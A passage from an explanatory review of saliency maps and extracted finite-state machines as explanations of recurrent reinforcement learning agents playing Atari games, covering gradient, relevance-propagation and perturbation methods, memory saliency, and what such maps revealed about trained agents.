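# Saliency maps and extracted finite-state machines as explanations of recurrent reinforcement learning agents

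## What needs explaining in a recurrent reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent often chooses its actions with a neural network, and in a recurrent agent the network also carries a memory from one moment to the next. People can watch what such an agent does, but they can't interpret the numbers in its memory. Researchers have tried to explain trained recurrent agents with saliency maps and finite-state machines. A saliency map is a heat map over the input that shows how much each part affects the network's output. A finite-state machine replaces the memory with a finite number of states, drawn as a diagram with arrows between them.

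Much of the evidence comes from one group at Oregon State University and from agents that play Atari video games. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) presents saliency maps of such agents. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) extracts finite-state machines from agents of the same general design. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) uses the machines to argue that people's intuitions about salient inputs can be badly wrong.

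### Actions, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game, and selects an action, such as moving a paddle up. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. A policy can specify a single action or give a probability for each action, in which case the agent draws one at random according to those probabilities.

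Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Both the saliency work and the first machine-extraction work on Atari set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The value $V(s)$ of a situation $s$ is the expected return from $s$ onward if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the situation, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If a position in Pong has a value of 5 and moving up from it has a Q-value of 5.2, moving up has an advantage of 0.2.

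The distinction between a situation's value and the advantage of each action matters for explanation, because part of the screen can bear on how well the agent is doing without bearing on what it should do next. In the racing game Enduro, steering left or right makes practically no difference when no car is ahead (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*), so every action has an advantage near zero. The choice matters a great deal when a car is directly in front, but the value of the situation is worth estimating in both cases.

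Many of the Atari agents in this literature compute both a policy and a value. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the training method, A3C, which is an "actor-critic" method, where the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the value. During training, an action becomes more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated. The actor and critic normally share a single network up to the last layer, where it splits into a set of action probabilities and one number for the value. After training, only the actor's output selects actions, so explaining the critic does not by itself explain the agent's behaviour.

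### Why one frame is not enough

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball and the paddles are, but not which way the ball is moving, which a player needs to know to place the paddle. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) use this example to explain partial observability in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. The full state of an Atari game is stored in the console's 128 bytes of memory, but the agent receives only the picture. The standard formal model of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of hidden states, actions, rewards, rules for how states change, and a rule for which observation each state produces.

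One remedy is to give the network several recent frames at once. Four are usually enough. Hausknecht and Stone looked through 49 Atari games and found none that remained partially observable with the last four frames as input. The other remedy is to feed in one frame at a time and let the network keep a memory. They built such a network and tested it on "Flickering Pong", where each frame has a 50% chance of being blank. It played well, and individual memory units responded to events that no single frame can show, such as the ball rebounding off a paddle.

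On nine ordinary games, though, the recurrent network did only about as well on average as the one with stacked frames. Memory supplies information missing from the current frame, and how much is missing depends on the game. The fact that an agent has a memory is therefore only weak evidence that it uses the memory for anything elaborate.

### The recurrent policy, step by step

Koul and colleagues write a recurrent policy as three operations. A feature extractor, for images usually a convolutional network, reduces the observation $o_t$ to a shorter list of numbers, the features $f_t$. The policy reads an action off the hidden state $h_t$, which is the memory vector. A transition function $\delta$ combines features and memory into the next hidden state:

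$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$$

The usual choices for $\delta$ are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both use learned gates to control how much old memory they keep and how much new information they add at each step.

Taken literally, the indices in the equations make $a_t$ depend on a memory that does not yet include the current frame. But when Koul and colleagues build a machine, they record the old memory, the current features, the new memory and the action selected after the transition, so the current frame does affect the current action through the updated memory. In a diagram drawn from such records, the state that an observation's arrow points to is labelled with the action the agent takes in response.

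People cannot interpret $h_t$ by reading its values. It contains 32 numbers in Koul and colleagues' Atari agents and 256 in Greydanus and colleagues'. The numbers vary continuously, so the same vector may never occur twice, and training does not assign a meaning to any of them. The speed of the ball, for example, might be spread over a dozen numbers, each of which also varies with other things. A heat map over $h_t$ would therefore highlight numbers with no known meaning, whereas a viewer of a heat map over the screen can see which object a bright patch covers.

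Danesh and colleagues open their paper by asking what roles observations and memory play in the decisions of recurrent networks. For any given agent, this means asking which parts of the input affect the action and what the memory is for. Saliency maps address the first question, while extracted machines mainly address the second, although they also show whether observations affect the course of play at all.

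### Moore machines and Mealy machines

A Moore machine is a finite-state machine in which each state carries one output, here an action. It has:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the start state
- a finite set of observation symbols
- a finite set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol
- a policy, which gives the action for each state

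A finite-state machine has the same structure as a recurrent policy, but uses finite sets where the network has continuous vectors. This shared structure makes it possible to extract a machine from the network once the vectors have been turned into symbols, which the Atari work does by quantisation.

Suppose a finite-state machine controls the paddle in a flickering game. It has three states, Wait (stay still), Rise (move up), and Fall (move down), and it starts in Wait. Its observation symbols are "above" when the ball is above the paddle, "below" when the ball is below it, and "blank" when the screen is blank. From every state, "above" leads to Rise, "below" leads to Fall, and "blank" leaves the state unchanged. The sequence above, blank, blank, below therefore produces the actions up, up, up, down. The paddle keeps rising during the two blank frames because the machine's state serves as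 a memory of where the ball was last seen.

Small changes to the arrows alter what the memory does. Without the "blank" symbol, each observation leads to the same state wherever the machine was before. The machine then remembers nothing useful. It is a rule from observations to actions, and it needs three states only because a Moore machine needs one for each action. If instead every symbol leads from Wait to Rise, from Rise to Fall and from Fall to Wait, the paddle repeats stay, up, down. A policy like this, which plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of observations, is called open-loop. All three machines have three states, so judging how much an agent remembers requires looking at where the arrows go as well as the number of states.

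In a Mealy machine, the action depends on the current observation as well as the state, so the memoryless paddle rule needs only one state. The sizes of two extracted machines are therefore comparable only if both follow the same convention about what the action depends on. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) choose Mealy-like controllers in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* because they can be smaller. They define a finite-state controller as a finite set of memory nodes with a start node, a rule for acting and a rule for moving between nodes, where both rules may involve chance. They also describe recurrent networks as state machines, but with an infinite space of possible memories.

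### Local and global, faithful and plausible

Saliency maps and extracted machines are both post-hoc explanations, which researchers make after an agent has finished training. An intrinsic explanation instead comes from a policy that is readable by design, such as a short list of rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way of classifying them. However, one recurring distinction is between local explanations, which cover one choice of action, and global explanations, which describe the whole policy.

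A saliency map is local, since it applies to one frame. To learn an agent's strategy from saliency maps, a person has to look at many of them and generalise, and Danesh and colleagues object that this step relies on subjective human interpretation. An extracted machine is global because it covers all the behaviour used to build it, but it replaces pictures and memory vectors with symbols that someone still has to interpret.

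Either kind of explanation can be convincing and wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. (Much of the reinforcement learning literature calls the latter fidelity.) They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a language model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since a person able to judge it would already understand the model. They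 also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs.

Fidelity tests depend on the form of the explanation. If the explanation is itself a policy, as a finite-state machine is, one can count how often it agrees with the original policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) measures fidelity as the share of states in which both choose the same action. A machine that matched the network in 940 of 1,000 states would score 94%.

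A saliency map doesn't choose actions, so it needs a different test. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual test is to remove the parts of the input that the map marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. For the same number of altered pixels, a larger drop means higher fidelity.

Agreement scores have a weakness in long games, because at 99% agreement a thousand decisions still include ten mismatches. In a game like Q*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the edge, which loses a life. A deeper problem is that treating matching actions as evidence of matching reasons assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind much of the work on faithfulness. It is least safe where the environment never varies, because a policy that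 watches the ball and a policy that replays a memorised sequence can then take the same action at every step.

### Atari games and determinism

The Atari games come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform that runs dozens of Atari 2600 games and gives the agent the screen image and the score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, say the platform is popular because its games are varied, challenging for humans, and designed by an independent party, so no experimenter could have tailored them to a favourite method. The games are also easy to look at, which suits research on explanation.

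In their original form, nearly all of these games are deterministic. Each starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produces the same game. An agent can therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence. Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with the Brute, an algorithm that stores the histories it has tried and mostly follows the best one so far, occasionally acting at random. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, compared with 673 for DQN, a standard deep learning agent.

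They then added "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average score fell to 148, while DQN's barely changed, at 687. So not every learning agent relies on determinism, but an ordinary score in a deterministic game doesn't show which ones do.

Sticky actions are the default in the current version of the platform, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* documentation, but the machine-extraction studies used the older, deterministic setting. Koul and colleagues used six games, repeating each chosen action for four frames, and Danesh and colleagues used seven. If an agent in such a game always takes its most probable action, every episode is identical. A recurrent agent can then play without using the screen, because $h_{t+1}$ depends on $h_t$ and the memory can serve as a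 step counter. An agent could therefore reach the maximum score of 21 in Pong either by following the ball or just by counting steps.

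## How is a saliency map of an agent computed?

A researcher computes a saliency map by picking an output of the network to explain, such as the Q-value of one action, the actor's action scores or the critic's value estimate. The saliency method then scores each pixel, patch or object on the screen by its effect on that output, and a heat map shows the scores as colours.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for computing saliency maps into three groups. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation splits the output among the neurons that produced it and works backward to the pixels. Perturbation methods alter part of the image, run the network again and compare the outputs.

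### Gradients

The simplest score for a pixel is the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel's brightness. The full set of these derivatives is the Jacobian. Wang and colleagues computed Jacobian maps for Atari agents whose "dueling" network estimates the value and the advantages in separate branches. This gave them two maps of the same frame:

$$|\nabla_s \hat V(s)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\nabla_s \hat A(s,a^*)|, \quad a^* = \arg\max_a \hat A(s,a)$$

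The first map marks pixels that affect the estimated value of the situation. The second marks pixels that affect how much better the preferred action looks than the alternatives, so a pixel can be bright in one map and dark in the other.

Jacobian maps take little compute, because one backward pass through the network yields the derivatives of an output with respect to every pixel. But they only describe the effect of tiny changes. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) explain the map as a linear approximation, $Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b$, which holds near the current frame and whose weights $w$ are the saliency scores. A large weight means that a small change to the pixel is enough to change the Q-value, but that change may not correspond to anything that can happen in the game. Greydanus and colleagues object that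 following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images.

Derivatives can also miss inputs that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. A ball detector inside a game-playing network could behave the same way. Once the ball is clearly visible, making it slightly brighter would not change the detector's output, so a Jacobian map would leave the ball dark.

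### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect derivatives along a path of images. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average derivative for pixel $i$ as the picture fades in, and the factor in front is that pixel's change from its baseline. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

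This match holds in general. The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. If an agent's value estimate is 5 for the current frame and 1 for the baseline, the pixel scores sum to 4, though some may be negative. The scores in a Jacobian map need not sum to this difference. Computing scores with this property takes more computation, which Sundararajan and colleagues put at between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

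The scores depend on the baseline. Any pixel with the same brightness in the image and the baseline gets a score of zero, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. With a black baseline, the black background of an Atari game therefore always gets a score of zero, even if the agent's choice depends on a region being empty.

Completeness doesn't settle how to divide the total either. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method, borrowed from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the effects, which gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They argued that their method is the only one of its kind to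 satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers have since found counterexamples, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gives new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfy.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, applied integrated gradients to an agent playing CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They attributed the agent's value estimate to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, because that layer contained recognisable detectors for coins, enemies and other objects. If $F$ maps the layer's activity to the value estimate $V(x)$ for an observation $x$, the scores sum to $V(x) - F(0)$. Positive scores mark what raises the agent's estimated chance of reaching the coin, and negative scores what lowers it. They chose a network without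 memory so that they would not have to visualise several frames at once.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation also aims to divide up the output, but it uses bookkeeping rules in place of derivatives. It begins with the output score and passes it down one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used this rule for most layers of their Atari agents:

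$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \alpha\, p_{ij} R_j + \beta\, n_{ij} R_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}, \quad n_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution to neuron $j$ from neuron $i$ in the layer below, split into positive and negative parts. Each fraction sums to 1 over $i$, so the amounts passed down add up to $R_j$ as long as $\alpha + \beta = 1$. For the bottom layers, Lapuschkin and colleagues shared the relevance either equally or in proportion to the squared weights. Both rules ignore pixel brightness, so a black background can receive relevance.

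Beylier and colleagues prefer this method because its maps are typically sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation. Sundararajan and colleagues object that its rules depend on how a network is wired internally, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different relevance maps. The derivatives of the whole function are the same for both networks.

### Hiding part of the picture

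Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. The oldest version, occlusion, slides a square patch of a single colour across the image. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, score the pixels under each patch by how far the Q-value of the originally chosen action falls. Up to a constant that disappears when the map is rescaled, the score is

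$$S = q(I) - q(I')$$

where $I$ is the original image and $I'$ is the image with the patch.

Two general-purpose methods hide many places at once. RISE multiplies the image by $N$ random masks $M_n$, in which each cell stays visible with probability $p$, and scores a pixel $\lambda$ by the outputs obtained when it was visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

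The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. LIME cuts the image into irregular regions, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output based on which regions are present. The weights of that model are the saliency scores.

A solid patch removes information but also adds some. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square has edges and a colour of its own, and might make an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They replaced the patch with a local blur:

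$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t + M(i,j) \odot (\bar I_t - I_t)$$

The image $\bar I_t$ is the whole frame smoothed by a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 3$. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a Gaussian centred on pixel $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The perturbed frame is therefore mostly the blurred image near that pixel and stays unchanged far from it. If the mask is centred on the ball in Pong, the ball smears out and its exact position becomes uncertain. If the mask covers only uniform background, blurring changes nothing and the score is zero.

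The network then processes the altered frame, and Greydanus and colleagues compute one score for the actor and another for the critic:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac12 \left\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\|^2$$

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac12 \left( V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t}) \right)^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to now, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blur applied, and $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, the action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. They blurred every fifth pixel in each direction, which made 256 altered copies of each 80-by-80 frame, and then enlarged the coarse grid of saliency scores to cover the screen.

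In most of their pictures the actor's map is blue and the critic's is red. The brightness of the two colours isn't directly comparable, since the actor's score is in squared logits and the critic's is in squared units of value. Squaring also removes the sign, so a bright patch shows that blurring changed the output but not whether the output went up or down.

### Whole objects, and the action that was chosen

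Iyer and colleagues hide objects instead of patches. They locate each object by template matching, which slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and looks for places that resemble it. They then paint over the object in the background colour to get a new frame $s_o$, and compare the Q-values of the chosen action $a$:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

A positive $w$ means that the Q-value drops when the object disappears, so the object is good for the agent, while a negative $w$ means that the agent would be better off without it. The amount of computation grows with the number of objects, which is usually small. Someone has to supply the templates, and anything without a template can't appear in the map.

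*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that both the blur score and the Q-drop highlight things that have little to do with the chosen action. In its example, the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of practically every move, including the bishop move, so both methods mark it as salient. Removing a certain black pawn raises the value of a different bishop move without changing the value of the chosen one. This changes the list of action scores, so the blur score marks the pawn too.

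Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts by converting Q-values into shares with the softmax function, where $\hat a$ is the chosen action:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

$\Delta p$ is how much the chosen action's share falls when the feature is removed and the state becomes $s'$. If all Q-values fall by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero, which solves the problem with the white queen.

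The second ingredient leaves out the chosen action and computes shares among the remaining ones, $P_{\text{rem}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, compares these shares after and before the change. SARFA turns it into a similarity $K$ and combines the two ingredients with a harmonic mean:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

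$K$ equals 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and shrinks towards 0 as that standing changes. The harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$ is low whenever either is low, so a feature scores highly only if hiding it makes the chosen action less attractive and leaves the other actions in proportion. Puri and colleagues intend the scores to lie between 0 and 1, but the formula as written does not ensure this, because $\Delta p$ is negative when hiding a feature makes the chosen action more attractive.

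Anyone implementing SARFA should take the formula from the original paper, because the appendix to Huber and colleagues' benchmark defines $K$ as the divergence itself. This may only be an error in the write-up, but a implementation that followed it would reverse the meaning of $K$ and give a score of zero to a feature that affects only the chosen action.

### Three maps of one decision

A made-up example shows how much these formulas can disagree. An agent has three actions with Q-values (2, 1, 0) and chooses the first. Treating the Q-values as logits allows all three formulas to be applied to the same numbers. A researcher hides the ball, the score display and a third object in turn, recomputing the Q-values each time.

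| Hidden object | New Q-values | Blur formula | Q-drop | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Score display | (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Third object | (2, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The blur formula adds up the squared changes and halves the total. For the score display, this gives $\tfrac12(1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2) = 1.5$. The Q-drop uses only the first number, which falls from 2 to 1 when either the ball or the score display is hidden.

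For SARFA, the first action starts with a share of $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) \approx 0.665$. Hiding the ball reduces it to about 0.422, so $\Delta p \approx 0.243$. The other two actions still have Q-values of 1 and 0, so $D_{KL} = 0$, $K = 1$, and the score is $2(0.243)/(1.243) \approx 0.39$. Hiding either of the other objects leaves the first action's share at 0.665, so $\Delta p$ and the SARFA score are zero.

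The score display is the brightest object on the blur map, and the ball is the dimmest. The Q-drop map shows the two as equally important, while SARFA shows only the ball. The maps differ because each formula measures something different. The blur formula measures how much the outputs change overall, the Q-drop measures how much the chosen action's value falls in absolute terms, and SARFA measures how much it falls relative to the alternatives. Only hiding the ball brings the agent close to acting differently, because it leaves the first two actions tied. Hiding the third object only swaps the ranking of the two actions that the agent wasn't going to take.

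Blurring the score display lowers all the numbers by 1. If the numbers are an actor's logits, this leaves every action probability unchanged, so the blur formula can give its highest score to an object that has no effect on behaviour. The same formula applied to probabilities instead of logits would give about 0.05 for the ball, 0 for the score display and 0.02 for the third object.

A uniform drop in Q-values reflects a real change in the value of the situation, but not in the relative merits of the actions. Huber and colleagues stress that Q-values combine the value of the state with the merits of each action, and the state's value can be much the larger part. For an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of 0.04 between the best and second-best action. An object that shifts the state's value by 1% moves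 every Q-value by about 0.15, almost four times that gap, without necessarily changing which action the agent chooses.

SARFA also gives low scores when the gap between action values is small. Two actions whose values differ by 0.04 have softmax shares of 51% and 49%, so even if perturbing an object closes the gap completely, $\Delta p$ is only 0.01. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would widen the gaps and raise the scores, even if the agent's choices stayed the same.

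A simpler way to remove the shared part is to subtract the average Q-value, which is how the dueling network defines its advantages. In the example, the chosen action's advantage starts at 1. It falls by 0.67 when the ball is hidden and does not change for the other two objects. This gives the same ranking as SARFA without the softmax or the harmonic mean, but it does not penalise side effects on other actions as $K$ does. $K$ may not matter much when $\Delta p$ is small. If hiding the ball had given Q-values of (1, 0, 1), which also reverses the order of the other two actions, $K$ would drop to 0.68, but the final score would drop only from 0.39 to 0.36.

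### What a map of a recurrent agent covers

The formulas so far compare two versions of the current input. A recurrent agent also acts on its hidden state, which comes from earlier frames. In Greydanus and colleagues' method, the altered sequence $I'_{1:t}$ differs from the original only in its last frame:

$$I'_{1:t} = \big(I_1, \dots, I_{t-1}, \Phi(I_t,i,j)\big)$$

The network therefore receives a blurred frame together with a memory built from sharp ones. If the memory already holds the ball's position and direction, the agent loses little information when the ball is blurred for a single frame. A dark ball on the map can mean that the agent ignores the ball, or that it relies on the ball but doesn't need to see it in that frame. Hausknecht and Stone's Flickering Pong agent, which played well with about half its frames blank, shows that the second possibility is realistic.

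In principle, one could also blur an earlier frame and rerun the network from that point. But testing 256 positions on each of the last 100 frames would take 25,600 altered histories to explain a single action, and would produce 100 heat maps, which are much harder to take in than one.

As a shortcut, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the LSTM's cell state by 1% instead of altering the frames. The cell state is the part of the LSTM's memory that carries information from step to step. They measured the change in the policy with the same kind of score. The cell state has no spatial layout, so the result is a single number per time step, plotted as a curve. The curve peaked immediately before the ball hit the paddle in Pong and Breakout, but they saw no clear pattern in Space Invaders.

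The result may mean that the agents rely on memory most at the moment of contact, but Greydanus and colleagues call it preliminary and offer another explanation, that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, whether in the memory or elsewhere. One could test this by also shrinking the features of the current frame by 1% and checking whether that curve peaks at the same time. Even a clean result would show only when the memory matters, not what its 256 numbers encode or which past frame that information came from, because all the numbers are shrunk together.

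### Following gradients into the past

Gradients offer a cheaper route to past frames, because a backward pass can continue through the memory to every earlier input. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show why the resulting maps can mislead. For an output $S_c$ at the final step $T$, the saliency of an earlier input $x_t$ is

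$$\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_T}\, J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right|, \qquad \text{where } J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

The product has one factor $J_i$ for each step between the input and the output. In an LSTM, each factor eventually depends mainly on the forget gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old memory is kept. If every factor were 0.9, an input 50 steps back would keep only about 0.5% of its saliency, so the map would show earlier inputs as less salient regardless of what they contained.

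They tested this on artificial sequences of 100 steps, made of random noise with a block of informative values at a known place. When the block covered steps 30 to 70, a standard LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used the block. Yet the overlap between its saliency map and the informative values was 0.000, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was also zero when the block came in the first 30 steps, but there the network classified only 53.4% of the sequences correctly, close to chance for two classes. The middle case is more convincing because a saliency map would not be expected to highlight a block that the network never learned to use.

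The middle case resembles the flat function that motivated integrated gradients. If a network stores a fact securely, a tiny change to the input that supplied the fact will barely affect the network's answer, but removing that input could change the answer.

A test on brain scans supports the same conclusion. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify which task a person had been doing from a recording that ended with a rest period. Networks trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the features in the LSTM's top 10% by saliency came from that period.

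Their remedy, input-cell attention, gives the LSTM a weighted summary of all inputs so far at every step, instead of only the current input. Gradients can then reach each past input directly instead of passing through the whole chain. With the informative block in the middle, the overlap rose to 0.124 and accuracy to 100%. This overlap is still low, although the measure also counts the random noise in the sequence as part of the target. The larger drawback for explaining existing agents is that the remedy changes the network, so a researcher would have to train a new agent, and the maps would describe that agent instead. Ismail and colleagues tested the remedy only on classification.

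Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, apply gradients through memory to reinforcement learning agents without adding such a component. They compute how strongly each pixel of an earlier observation $o_t$ affects the Q-values at a later step $n$:

$$\sum_{a} \left\| \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat s_n, a) \right\|_2^2$$

where $\hat s_n$ is the memory's summary of everything up to step $n$. A second version uses action probabilities in place of Q-values. Because individual maps invite cherry-picking, they also define a "recall density". For each episode they add up the gradient sizes over each frame's pixels, divide by the total for the episode, and average these shares over many episodes. The density shows which parts of an episode influence the final Q-values.

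Wang, He and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari-like games, each in a version that shows everything relevant on the current screen and a version that hides some of it. In the fully visible version, the best possible estimate depends only on the current frame, so all the density should fall at the end. But with all seven types of memory they tried, frames from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial influence, even though the networks had a direct connection that bypassed the memory. They call this pattern "value smearing".

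Saliency spreading too far into the past is compatible with Ismail and colleagues' finding that it fades too soon, because the two studies tested different models and tasks. Ismail and colleagues studied LSTM classifiers that needed old inputs, while Wang, He and colleagues studied other memory designs (including the GRU) in games where old frames were redundant. Recall density also measures shares of a total, so it doesn't show how large the gradients are. Whether saliency fades or spreads in a particular Atari agent has to be measured for that agent.

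Wang, He and colleagues tested whether old frames affect later decisions, because the smearing could be a harmless quirk of the gradients. They added noise to a single past frame and tracked the Q-values minus their average, which removes changes that affect all actions equally. One corrupted frame could change the preferred action long afterwards. They also shuffled the first few observations of an episode, so that the network could process each image normally and only the history was unusual. This disturbed later choices too. The effect therefore came through the memory, and a heat map computed by altering only the current frame would not show it.

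## What have saliency maps revealed, and do they help people judge an agent?

Researchers have mostly used saliency maps to infer an agent's strategy. They watch the agent play with the heat map laid over the screen and note which objects light up. Saulières counts 32 works that explain reinforcement learning agents with saliency maps, and most of the experiments used Atari games. An inferred strategy needs a check that doesn't depend on the map, and some of these studies include one. Others measured whether seeing the maps helped people understand the agent better.

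### Three strong Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues trained recurrent agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout until the agents clearly outscored human baselines. The researchers then made saliency videos of three episodes, 2,000 frames each, and noted the strategies that stood out.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From behaviour alone, Greydanus and colleagues thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top, but the saliency maps changed their minds. While the ball approached, little was salient except the agent's own paddle, and even the ball was not. The ball became salient once the agent had played the shot. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent and was exploiting the game's determinism by carrying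 out a precise series of actions that reliably wins the point.

The ball would be dark in the saliency map of an agent that replays a memorised sequence, but it could also be dark for an agent that tracks the ball closely and holds its position in memory. Testing with a different opponent or sticky actions would have distinguished the two, since only the agent replaying a sequence should start to play badly. Greydanus and colleagues did not run such a test, though the finite-state machines that Danesh and colleagues later extracted from Pong agents are directly relevant.

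In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from ordinary video whether the agent was firing into dense clusters of aliens or picking out individual targets. In the saliency videos, one alien would light up in the actor's map, the agent would shoot at it, and the alien would then light up in the critic's map shortly before the reward arrived. They interpreted this as a sophisticated aiming strategy. If they are right, the alien lit up in the actor's map should usually be the next one hit, but they give only examples, not a count. Both maps also tended to be bright just above the ship. They suggest that the agent uses this region to determine whether it has cover or a clear shot, and the map is equally compatible with either.

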